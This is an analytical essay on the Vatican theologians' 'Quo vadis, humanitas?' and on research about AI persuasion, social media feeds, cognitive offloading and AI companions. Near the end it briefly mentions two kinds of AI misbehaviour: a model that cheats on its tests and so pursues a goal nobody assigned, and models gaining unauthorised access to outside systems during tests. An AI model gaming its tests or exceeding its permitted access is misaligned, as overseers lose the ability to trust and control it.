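Changing somebody's view of a policy is easier than changing their view of a presidential candidate. In a Nature study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

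Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to the facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country tested. Chatbots could therefore mislead voters unevenly even if nobody intended it.

Vargiu and Nai compare the 2 to 3 points with political advertising, which realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is useful but rough, because a person can become 3 points warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the other one.

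The effects also fade. About a third of the change in support for a candidate remained after a month, and in the 2025 policy experiments 36 to 42 per cent remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation of about 14 minutes had still produced a lasting change, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

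In an election, how many voters a chatbot reaches and when it reaches them matter as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in twenty to have a chatbot conversation that raises support by 3 points, and a third of the effect remains on election day. Average support across the electorate then rises by 0.05 × 3 × ⅓, or 0.05 points. If half of all voters had the conversation on the eve of the vote, the rise would be 1.5 points, thirty times as large. The other side's chatbots would cancel some of the effect.

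Reaching half the electorate would be very hard. Participants in these studies were paid for their time, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Most voters can close the chat window. A company whose chatbot people already use every week doesn't have this problem, and it could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The theologians' remark about media that are "not neutral" fits this case.

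Elections also depend on who votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

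The AI conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't support the cause at first, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot might therefore affect an election more by getting supporters to act than by converting opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

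The petition experiments also tested techniques that sound more manipulative, such as stirring up emotion or making people imagine how much they would regret not signing. All of them increased signing. But supplying information about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for every technique combined, so most of the effect was possible without psychological pressure.

### Feeds and hostility between parties

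Paragraph 45 combines two explanations for hostility on social media, that people hear only from their own side and that they see hostile posts. The second has better evidence. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no evidence that exposure to like-minded sources affected polarisation, and switching to a chronological feed made no difference either.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), published in Science in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied how much hostile political content people saw on X. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American users, who installed a browser extension. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. After three days of unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down in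 some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. In all, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 0–100 scale, than people with unchanged feeds. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That is a large change for one week, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double. People who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and the opposite was true of those who saw more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

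The two-degree shift in the X experiment is much smaller than the shift a chatbot produced in conversation, though the scales measure different things. It is closer to manipulation in one respect, because people can see a chatbot's argument and reply to it, whereas 74 per cent of participants in the X experiment noticed no effect on their experience of the site. They had agreed to take part in a study, but ordinary users rarely know why a post has reached the top of their feed.

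The experiment also gives some reason for optimism. Showing fewer hostile posts had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts, so a platform might be able to calm its users without losing much business. Hostile political posts didn't attract more engagement than moderate ones either, which is weak evidence against the idea in paragraph 43 that people win recognition by shouting. AI sorted the posts, so the same technology could reduce the hostility that worries the theologians.

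### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In footnote 57, the theologians cite "various recent studies by MIT" on AI's effect on thinking but name only one, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. Fifty-four people each wrote three short essays while caps recorded the electrical activity in their brains. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used Google and a third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

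In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped methods. Those who had relied on ChatGPT and now wrote alone showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. The researchers took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that remains after people stop using the tool. But only some of the 18 had switched away from ChatGPT, while the rest had switched to it, and all of them were writing on topics they had already covered. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that Kosmyna herself warned against reading too much into the results. She said stronger connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can also mean that someone is thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

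Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their critique *Comment on*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they corrected for chance findings. The study's results and discussion contradict each other on who quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's weakness lies in its idea of what cognition is as well as in its technical methods.

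The trouble with quoting is also less alarming than it sounds, because people find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. The Google group quoted as well as the group with no help, so relying on a tool doesn't always make quoting harder.

Better evidence appeared after the theologians had finished the document. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results at first, but after it was removed they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without it. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve for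 them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests.

These findings support the theologians' cautious statement that delegating mental work "could" diminish people's agility, but they don't show a steady decline. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility that people who delegate more become less able to work alone and so delegate even more. How people use AI probably matters too. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist, told Scientific American that chatbots teach best when they prompt students to reflect and don't simply give answers.

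However, the theologians attach footnote 57 to a different claim, that AI may narrow human knowledge to what it can process and push questions of meaning aside. Kosmyna and colleagues didn't test this. One of their essay questions was whether people should always think before they speak, and ChatGPT could help with that as easily as with arithmetic. Chatbots therefore don't exclude such questions, though they may answer them badly.

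None of this research tests whether people who rely on AI become easier to manipulate. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 persuasion experiments, in which AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge seems to give people only a little protection.

### Lost historical memory

The theologians offer the least evidence for their claims about history. In paragraph 68, they write that computers "do not remember; they merely store data", and that a culture that relies on stored data will lose its living memory of the past and its hope for the future. Whether remembering differs from storing data is a philosophical question that no experiment could settle. Surveys could show whether people now know or care less about history, but the theologians cite only philosophers, social critics,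 other theologians and Pope Francis.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also gives AI only a small part in causing "cultural amnesia." Paragraph 70 lists three causes: prosperity, which makes people forget God; the belief that science can solve every problem; and resignation to a life without great hopes. All three could exist without computers. Digital technology may make them worse, but it has also put archives and eyewitness testimony within reach of anyone with a phone, and the theologians don't weigh this against the loss of cultural memory.

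The warning about revisionism and denial is more plausible than the general argument behind it. A chatbot can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, and people rarely spot the inaccurate ones, so it could argue effectively for a false version of a war or a massacre. But the large persuasion experiments dealt with present-day politics, and people may hold what they learned about the past from their families and schools more firmly than their opinions about housing or tax.

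## Why does the document answer with relationships and human dignity?

The theologians answer with relationships and dignity because they trace control and manipulation to a mistake about what a person is. In paragraph 39 they warn that human action is becoming "material", and in paragraph 125 they write that nobody can legitimately reduce a person to an object. But they aim most of this answer at transhumanism and posthumanism, and never explain how it would stop a government or a company from controlling people.

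### Dignity as a gift

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" treats human worth, like life itself, as something nobody makes or earns. Paragraph 2 describes being a person "with infinite dignity" as a free gift. Paragraph 100 explains that God thought of and willed each human being, so nobody exists by chance or necessity. Paragraph 109 adds, quoting the Vatican's 2024 declaration *Dignitas infinita*, that people neither claim nor deserve their dignity. It follows that they can't lose it by being poor, disabled or useless to an employer, and that no state or company can take it away, since neither gave it.

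"Infinite" describes people's worth, though the theologians consider people themselves finite. If a person's worth has no limit, nobody can weigh it against a profit. But when two patients need the same hospital bed, their dignity doesn't determine who gets it, because both have infinite dignity. It only rules out some reasons for choosing between them, such as which one earns more.

The theologians come closest to a rule against social control in paragraph 100, where they write that people can't be subjected to any "exclusively political, economic or social measure" that diminishes their dignity. In English, "measure" can mean a policy, so the sentence may limit what a government can do to people. But the word can also mean a yardstick, and then the rule would cover how anyone rates people, including a police force that labels someone "high risk." The yardstick fits the passage better, because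 the theologians have just written that no definition can fully describe a person. Either way, the word "exclusively" narrows the rule considerably, so a bank may still rate a borrower's finances if it doesn't treat the rating as the borrower's whole worth.

Paragraph 111, which also draws on *Dignitas infinita*, explains how control can harm human dignity even though people can't lose it. Everyone has dignity from the start, but people express or obscure it through free choices, and they need certain economic, social, legal, political and cultural conditions to choose freely. Citizens of a surveillance state therefore keep their dignity but lose some of the conditions they need to live by it. A theologian could use this passage to argue for particular laws, though the Theological Commission doesn't.

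### What is "integral"?

The theologians apply the word "integral" to development and vocation. Carbajo-Núñez (2026), also a theologian, divides integral development into three dimensions: material wealth, cooperation between social groups, and a spiritual dimension that includes happiness and the quality of life. *Quo vadis, humanitas? Human development and integral ecology* appeared on the blog of the Alphonsian Academy, a school of moral theology in Rome.

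"Integral vocation" applies the same idea to one person's life. God calls the whole person, so a plan that covers only a career and a secure income leaves most of the call unanswered. In paragraph 103 the theologians describe a "culture of non-vocation", in which young people plan for nothing else, and add that a life project designed entirely alone "paradoxically reflects conformity with the dominant mentality". This is nearly a theory of manipulation, since people with no settled purpose may easily adopt whatever purpose an advertiser or a politician offers them. The theologians give no evidence for it beyond a 1997 Church text on vocations, and they don't connect it with AI.

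The official English text doesn't contain the phrase "integral human dignity", which has circulated as a name for the remedy. The phrase probably merges "human dignity" and "integral human development", which Agenzia SIR, for example, mentions in the same sentence of its summary. It is a little misleading, because development can be partial, whereas the theologians hold that everyone's dignity is complete from the beginning.

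### From belonging to resistance

According to paragraphs 86 to 88, children learn their own worth because their parents welcome and care for them, not by reasoning about it, and this early dependence later makes them able to act freely. Paragraph 90 extends the argument from the family to the "people", meaning a community that shares a territory, a history and a culture. The theologians write that nobody has an identity without belonging to a people, "even if experienced critically". The widest community a person belongs to is humanity as a whole.

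Belonging also involves giving. In paragraph 120 the theologians quote the Second Vatican Council's teaching that human beings can fully find themselves only through a sincere gift of themselves, then draw on Pope Francis for the claim that people know themselves only by meeting others. A person who treats friends merely as an audience would therefore miss what friendship offers, however many friends they had.

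In paragraph 85 the theologians call these ties "almost a barrier" to a uniform globalisation. Globalisation isn't the same as social control, but paragraph 71 brings the two closer by criticising a single mass-produced culture in which "powerful forces" protect their own interests at the expense of weaker cultures. The theologians don't explain how a family dinner or a village festival would hinder those forces.

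One plausible explanation is that relationships meet people's need for recognition. The theologians earlier describe people who compete for attention online because they are unsure who they are, and in paragraph 110 they write that love meets the same need. Somebody whose friends and family already value them has less reason to perform for strangers, and perhaps less reason to trust a machine that flatters them.

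Relationships also help people check what they see on a screen. A friend can tell you that a story is false, and neighbours who compare letters may find that the same office has refused all of them for the same bad reason. It is also harder to turn people against a group if they know some of its members. According to paragraph 121, people who learn to listen to others accept their right to be different. Without this acceptance, the theologians warn in Francis's words, a society can find subtle ways to make people "insignificant, irrelevant, of no value to society".

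Even with these additions, the argument has two weaknesses. A barrier to uniformity may do little to stop AI, because software can address every people in its own language and praise every family's customs. Belonging can also spread falsehoods. The online "tribes" of paragraph 45 attract people partly by giving them plenty of recognition. The theologians would reply that good belonging stays open to outsiders, as they write in paragraphs 92 and 155. The distinction is fair, but it means that the protection depends largely on openness, which close-knit groups don't always have.

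### What the theologians ask people to do

The practical requests are scattered across the last three chapters and the conclusion. None of them is specifically about control or manipulation, so the last column of the table gives only a likely connection.

| Request | Paragraph | Whom it addresses | How it might help against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every family the social and economic conditions to raise children | 89 | Nobody by name, but presumably governments | Families under less strain have more time for each other |
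| Build solid bonds through social dialogue | 121 | Everyone | Opponents become harder to demonise |
| Work across academic disciplines and the arts | 158 | People and institutions in business, universities, culture and politics | Engineers and lawyers could turn the principles into rules |
| Let responsibility grow along with technology | 159 | Nobody by name | Depends on who takes the responsibility |
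| Watch what new developments do to the poorest | 164 | Christians | Somebody notices harm to people with little power to complain |

The request about responsibility, which CNA put in its opening sentence, is the vaguest. A minister, a programmer and a parent could all agree with it and each assume it was meant for someone else. Carbajo-Núñez is more specific and assigns some of the responsibility to entrepreneurs, who should combine innovation with social responsibility and care for the environment. They would still be free to decide how much responsibility to take on, and Joe Benton's point about competition between AI companies also applies to them.

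The request about the poorest is the most clearly linked to social control. In paragraph 164, the theologians ask Christians to act as "humble sentinels" for people who "count for nothing because they are of no use" to the powerful. In the Dutch benefits affair, many families suffered for years before the government admitted the injustice. A parish that helped people with their paperwork might have noticed the pattern earlier, though it couldn't have changed the rule.

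The theologians do want stronger international institutions, but to protect land, water and air. In paragraph 94 they argue that no country can protect the common good through local policies alone, and they call for institutions that are "sufficiently authoritative and just". Much of this reasoning would apply equally well to AI, since a model trained in one country can affect people in every other, but the theologians don't make that connection. In paragraph 95 they ask who is qualified to decide on the destiny of all, and then turn to banks and the monetary system. They propose no AI law, ban or regulator, although popes have called for regulation elsewhere.

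This omission is understandable in a work about what a human being is. In paragraph 158 the theologians acknowledge that theology needs help from other fields before it can become "lived and concrete experience". They may have left the policy to people who know more about it.

### AI companions and loneliness

If close relationships protect people, it matters whether AI is replacing those relationships. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice.

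About 93 per cent also had at least one strong in-person friendship. They must include at least 26 of the 33 per cent who used AI as a companion, so most young people who did so hadn't replaced human friends with AI. In most countries, these users were also more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as middling than as either high or low.

Some of the findings support the theologians. Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although the researchers warn they can't tell which came first. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as an illness or a move to a new town, may cause both.

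Six in ten of the young people often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, and those who did this found it about as helpful as others found time with someone in person. These are people's own judgements, and scrolling might help for an evening but not over a year. But if the comfort feels the same, the theologians may not change what people do by telling them that friends are better for them.

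Two other surveys suggest how much people now confide in AI. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of American adult internet users turned to AI for emotional or social matters. A company that stores these conversations learns things that people keep from their own families and that a manipulator would want to know.

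An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a survey. In the experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

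By the end, the participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so loneliness could have led to the long conversations instead of resulting from them, as in the Gallup survey.

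The random assignments give firmer but mixed evidence. After the researchers accounted for time spent, people who discussed personal topics, as they might with a companion, were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text on both loneliness and dependence, except when people used it for long periods. These results make it hard to give a simple rule for which kinds of chatbot are safe.

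Neither the survey nor the trial measured whether people with close friends are harder to manipulate. A lonely person may still be very good at spotting false claims. The closest evidence is an exploratory finding by Fang and colleagues that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. To test the remedy, researchers could offer a mentor or a befriending scheme to a randomly chosen group of isolated people, then check months later whether a persuasive chatbot swayed them less than the rest. The result might not support the theologians' view, because friends pass on rumours as well as corrections.

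The survey suggests that trusted adults outside the family may help. Among young people with no friends, online or in person, the lack of such an adult was the characteristic that stood out most. The link remained substantial after the researchers accounted for age, country and how well the young people got on with their parents. This finding fits the theologians' view that people need a community wider than the household. A teacher, a coach or a parish priest could be that trusted adult.

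### Can a family restrain a government?

A woman with a devoted family can still lose her benefits because of a risk score. Her relatives can comfort her and perhaps lend her money, but they can't inspect the software. Close ties may even make control easier, since a police state can threaten somebody's parents or children. This seems to rule out relationships as a complete remedy for social control.

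The objection is weaker if relationships are only part of the response. People who campaign for a law, join a union or sue a ministry need to trust each other first. Solidarity, the Polish trade union that helped to end communist rule in 1989, relied on Catholic parishes during the years when it was illegal. But it also needed negotiations and an election to turn that support into power. The document leaves room for such institutions in paragraphs 94 and 111, but doesn't say which ones people should build to deal with AI.

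Families and peoples can also control their members. A father can read his daughter's messages, and a nation can punish anyone who doesn't fit in. The theologians deal with the second danger fairly well. In paragraph 92 they warn against a people that looks for unity only in ethnicity, language or the defence of its territory, and in paragraph 137 they balance the social side of life with individual rights. In paragraph 135 they repeat John Paul II's statement that nobody may subordinate a person to society "as a mere means or instrument", and in paragraph 155 they quote Benedict XVI against forms of totalitarianism that absorb the individual.

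The theologians have less to offer the daughter. Paragraphs 86 to 88 describe parental love at its best, centred on a smiling child. The theologians know that families fail. In paragraph 110 they mention "psychological, relational, cultural" reasons why some people can't feel loved, and in paragraph 142 they recall how the first families in Genesis broke apart. But the practical help they ask for is for families as a unit, which may do little for someone whose own family is the problem. A trusted adult outside the family might help more.

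### Do unbelievers have reason to agree?

The theologians ground dignity in God, and many of the people who write AI software or AI laws don't believe in God. But people can accept the conclusion for other reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms the dignity of all human beings without mentioning God, and the EU's ban on social scoring doesn't depend on theology. An atheist can also accept parts of the document's own argument, such as that nobody chooses to be born and that every adult began life completely dependent on others.

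A commentary on the religious site Patheos, *The Heresies of Today’s Technology*, recommends the document to Protestants as well. This shows that it has some appeal outside the Catholic Church, but Protestants already share most of its premises. ("Heresies" is the commentary's word for transhumanism and posthumanism. The theologians prefer to compare them with Gnosticism, an ancient religious outlook that sought salvation by escaping the body.)

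The religious foundation makes a difference in hard cases. Someone who bases dignity on reason or self-awareness has to explain why a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia has as much of it as anyone else. The theologians don't have this difficulty, because they hold that people keep their full dignity even when they can't use their abilities. Unbelievers can say instead that being human is enough, but then they have to explain why, and they may well be able to. Until they do, the theologians can fairly say that their account protects the weakest people more securely, at least for those who accept it.

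### The transhumanists' side

The theologians don't cite any transhumanist or posthumanist for the charges they make in paragraphs 57 to 60, which include resentment, elitism and a negative view of religion. The only two footnotes in the passage refer to Thomas Aquinas and to Hans Jonas, a philosopher who urged caution about technology. The notes to paragraphs 14 and 15 do list works by members of both movements.

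In "Transhumanist Values", which the theologians cite, Nick Bostrom makes wide access one of the conditions of the transhumanist project, so that ideally everyone would have the chance to benefit. The theologians may reasonably doubt that this would happen, since new medical treatments often reach rich people first. But they should then present inequality as a danger of the project, not as its aim.

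The charge about religion is partly right. According to Catholic World Report's *CNA explains*, many leading transhumanists see their movement as an improvement on traditional religions, and one of them, Max More, has written of the "sheer falsity and irrationality of religion". But the article also describes a Christian Transhumanist Association and a Mormon one, whose members regard new technologies as tools for spiritual transformation. The version in the National Catholic Register urges Catholics to talk with transhumanists who sincerely want to improve the human condition. In paragraph 158, the theologians invite many kinds of people to work with them, but they don't mention transhumanists.

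Transhumanists don't seem to have published much in reply to "Quo vadis, humanitas?", but Christian transhumanists have responded to Leo XIV's encyclical in a friendly tone. *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026) credits the pope with a pastoral approach and takes from the encyclical the question of what new technologies will do "to uplift the least among us". That question is very close to the theologians' concern in paragraph 164, and it suggests that these transhumanists are not elitist.

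Resentment is the hardest charge to judge, because it concerns motives. A transhumanist could say that wanting to cure ageing shows no more hatred of the body than wanting to cure cancer. The theologians welcome medical progress in paragraph 47, and in paragraph 55 they ask how far people may go in improving themselves but do not draw a line. So the two sides disagree partly about where treatment ends and enhancement begins. The comparison with Gnosticism fits people who hope to copy their minds into computers much better than those who want to keep a healthy body for longer. It fits Rosi Braidotti least, since her posthumanism emphasises bodies and their ties to other living things.

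The theologians' objection to social control doesn't depend on this portrait of transhumanists. A government that treats its citizens as raw material wrongs them even if transhumanists are generous and devout.

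## How do the warnings compare with other Vatican statements on AI?

Earlier Vatican texts had already made most of the points in paragraph 39 about control and manipulation, usually in more detail. "Quo vadis, humanitas?" mainly adds the fear that markets, politics and wars will move too fast for anyone to govern, and an account of a race towards AGI. Since May 2026, Pope Leo XIV has spoken more about weapons, human agency and the institutions that could restrain AI. The document proposes very little on these subjects.

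### An old fear about control

The first chapter of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* traces the fear of uncontrolled technology to earlier popes. Paragraph 27 quotes John Paul II's first encyclical, from 1979, where he wrote that humanity "seems ever to be under threat from what it produces", above all from the work of its intellect. He was writing during the Cold War, with weapons and pollution in mind, and he asked whether progress makes human life "more human". The document adds that nobody should leave the goal of development to "anonymous laws or mechanisms".

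Paragraph 29 cites Pope Francis, who wrote in his 2015 encyclical on the environment that people "stand naked and exposed" before their own growing power, which they can't control. He thought they lacked an ethic, a culture and a spirituality strong enough to set limits. He wasn't hostile to technology, and the theologians also quote his remark about the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper.

Francis attributes the loss of control to people's lack of self-restraint, whereas paragraph 39 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" attributes it to events that move too fast for anyone to control, however restrained they are. Even a careful general, for example, may have to decide within seconds if the enemy's software does. The papal quotations show that the theologians' worry has a long history in the Church, but they don't supply the missing argument that AI is making society ungovernable.

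Technology already seemed to be getting out of hand in 1979, and people have gone on governing themselves since. This gives a sceptic only weak grounds for thinking that the fear comes more from the people who have it than from the machines, because surviving one danger is little guide to how people will manage another. Nuclear weapons, the great fear of 1979, haven't destroyed the world partly because governments negotiated limits on them, and partly through luck.

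### Who sets an AI system's goals?

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova* in January 2025 with Francis's approval. Cardinal Fernández was one of its signatories and authorised the theologians' document, "Quo vadis, humanitas?", a year later. *Antiqua et nova* outranks that document and discusses AI at much greater length. All 117 of its paragraphs are about AI, though many approach it by comparing it with human intelligence.

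*Antiqua et nova* gives two reasons why people may lose control of AI systems. Very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its answer (paragraph 44), and as models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish" (paragraph 45). *Quo vadis, humanitas?* comes close to the first reason in paragraph 36, where it mentions inferences "unavailable to human calculation", but the reason it gives for uncontrollable algorithms is that some are undisclosed. The explanation in *Antiqua et nova* is better, because a law that ended secrecy wouldn't make the models easier to understand.

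The two documents also differ on who controls an AI system's goals. According to the Vatican's note, AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". "Quo vadis, humanitas?" describes the system itself as managing its "development objectives". The note is closer to the truth, but "ultimately" is too strong, because a model that learns to cheat on its tests is in effect pursuing a goal that nobody assigned.

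*Antiqua et nova* treats AGI more conventionally than "Quo vadis, humanitas?" does. It calls AGI hypothetical and doesn't tie it to quantum processors. The only race it describes is an arms race in autonomous weapons. Paragraph 41 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" adds a description of a race between AI developers, which later events have supported.

*Antiqua et nova* goes further than *Quo vadis, humanitas?* on catastrophe. Paragraph 101 reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk", meaning a danger to humanity's survival, and adds that this "demands serious attention". The next paragraph treats such risks as "theoretical" and considers misuse by malicious people more pressing. That was a reasonable order of priorities in January 2025. The word "theoretical" is harder to defend now that Anthropic has found its models gaining unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests,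 though those incidents were far from a catastrophe and misuse may still be the more urgent problem.

### Surveillance and the chance to change

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* mentions social control in half a sentence, while *Antiqua et nova* discusses surveillance in five paragraphs (90 to 94). *Antiqua et nova* argues that people's data record their relationships, and sometimes even what is on their conscience, so whoever holds the data can gain power over them. It says privacy protects the boundaries of a person's inner life and leaves them free to decide things for themselves. The note adds that surveillance can be used to control how believers express their faith.

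The Vatican doesn't reject all surveillance. Paragraph 93 accepts that there can be proper uses of AI, but calls surveillance unjustifiable when it aims to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many. This test concerns the purpose of a system, so measuring its accuracy can't show whether it passes. London's police cameras might pass if the watchlist contained violent criminals, but fail if it contained peaceful protesters. The wording needs some interpretation, because every arrest restricts somebody's freedom.

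Paragraph 94 is about social scoring, which the note defines as using AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. It quotes Francis, who objected that people shouldn't lose the opportunity "to change, grow, and contribute to society" because of their past. The usual complaint about such systems is that they make errors, but Francis's objection applies even when their predictions are accurate. Suppose a system correctly predicts that 70 per cent of prisoners with a certain record will reoffend after release, and a judge keeps all of them in prison for longer. The other 30 per cent never get the chance to show that they have changed. Better software might identify some of them, but Francis's objection would still apply to the rest.

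Francis's principle is hard to apply because judges, banks and employers all rely on people's records, with or without software. A bank that ignored missed repayments would soon be lending to people who couldn't repay. Francis asked for caution about handing such judgements to algorithms but didn't call for a ban. The EU's ban on social scoring is narrower and easier to apply. It wouldn't protect a reformed offender from a fair-looking score based on relevant offences, but Francis's principle might.

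*Antiqua et nova* is also firmer on several of the decisions about which the theologians express "serious doubts" in paragraph 40.

| Decision | *Antiqua et nova* | "Quo vadis, humanitas?", paragraph 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | A person must always decide on treatment (74); nobody should ration care mainly by cost or efficiency (75) | Serious doubts about automating the decision to provide care |
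| Judging people by their record | Caution, so that people keep the chance to change (94) | Serious doubts about automated loans and assessments of prisoners |
| Attacks in war | No machine should choose to kill a human being (100) | Serious doubts about automated decisions to attack |

A hospital or an army can act on the rules in the middle column, but it could also obey them in name only. For example, if a tired doctor approves whatever the software recommends, a person has still formally made the decision. Paragraph 46 of the note addresses part of this problem by warning people against relying too much on AI when they make decisions.

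### Fakes, feeds and affectionate chatbots

The Vatican linked control with manipulation before the current wave of AI. Paragraph 53 of *Antiqua et nova* warns that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and quotes Francis on "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive" that manipulate consciences and the democratic process. Francis had used those words about economic interests in the digital world in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The last sentence of paragraph 39 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* comes close to summarizing his statement.

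*Antiqua et nova* also warns about the danger of fakes, which paragraph 39 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* leaves out. It distinguishes false statements that AI produces by accident from deepfakes, which are false images, videos or recordings that people make to deceive or hurt someone. It also describes how people who know that anything could be fake gradually start to doubt things that are real, and different groups settle on their own versions of the facts.

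The Vatican concludes in paragraph 88 that AI-generated fake media require "careful regulation", and the word "careful" is important. Two journalists were detained in San Luis Potosí under a law against AI disinformation, which shows how powerful people can benefit both from public doubt about what is real and from a law meant to reduce that doubt.

The most specific papal warning about chatbots came on 24 January 2026, less than six weeks before the theologians' "Quo vadis, humanitas?", which contains no comparable warning. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's yearly World Day of Social Communications, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion" because they continually adapt to each person.

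The experiments support the pope's claim about how persuasive chatbots are, but they give less support to his explanation, since tailoring the argument to the person added very little. Chatbots also persuaded people who knew the chatbots were meant to persuade them, so the persuasion needn't be covert. In one way this is more worrying than the pope's account, because exposing the persuader may not be enough.

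Leo XIV's next point has been tested less. He writes that chatbots that are always available and "excessively 'affectionate'" can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". After months of conversations about someone's troubles, a chatbot has far more personal information than the few facts researchers gave their models, so personalisation may matter much more here than it did in the experiments, though nobody has yet shown that it does. The pope also worries that people who surround themselves with such systems live in "a world of mirrors" and stop meeting anyone who is truly different from them.

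He writes that there is "abundant evidence" that social media feeds designed to hold attention reward quick emotions, and says that they group people into bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage. The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram support his claim about outrage more than his claim about consensus.

Leo XIV is also much more specific than the theologians about who holds power over AI. He writes of "only a handful of companies", whose founders had recently appeared as the "Person of the Year 2025", and of their "oligopolistic control". He fears that AI systems can subtly influence behaviour and even rewrite history, including the Church's own. The theologians also worry about lost historical memory, in paragraphs 68 to 70, but they blame the culture in general. The pope's suspicion of a few large firms is easier to test, but it is incomplete because a small model that runs on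 a laptop can also be trained to persuade.

### Labels, lessons and laws

In January, Leo XIV wrote that the task is to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. He called on the heads of platforms to look beyond profit, and on developers to be open about the design principles and moderation systems behind their models. He asked media companies to clearly mark content that AI has generated or altered. He asked legislators to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots and to curb false or manipulative content. He also wanted schools to teach pupils how AI works and how to check its sources, and similar teaching to reach older people, who often feel left behind.

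These proposals are much more practical than anything the theologians offer against manipulation. Labels help people who would otherwise mistake a fake video for a real one, but they do less to protect people from a chatbot they already know is a chatbot. Lessons have limits too, since people who knew more about an issue were only slightly harder for AI to persuade. Rules about what companies may build could therefore matter more than labels or lessons, but the pope is vaguest about these rules. He doesn't explain how a law would prevent emotional attachment, and the trial of ChatGPT users by MIT and OpenAI gave no simple answer about which kinds of chatbot are safe.

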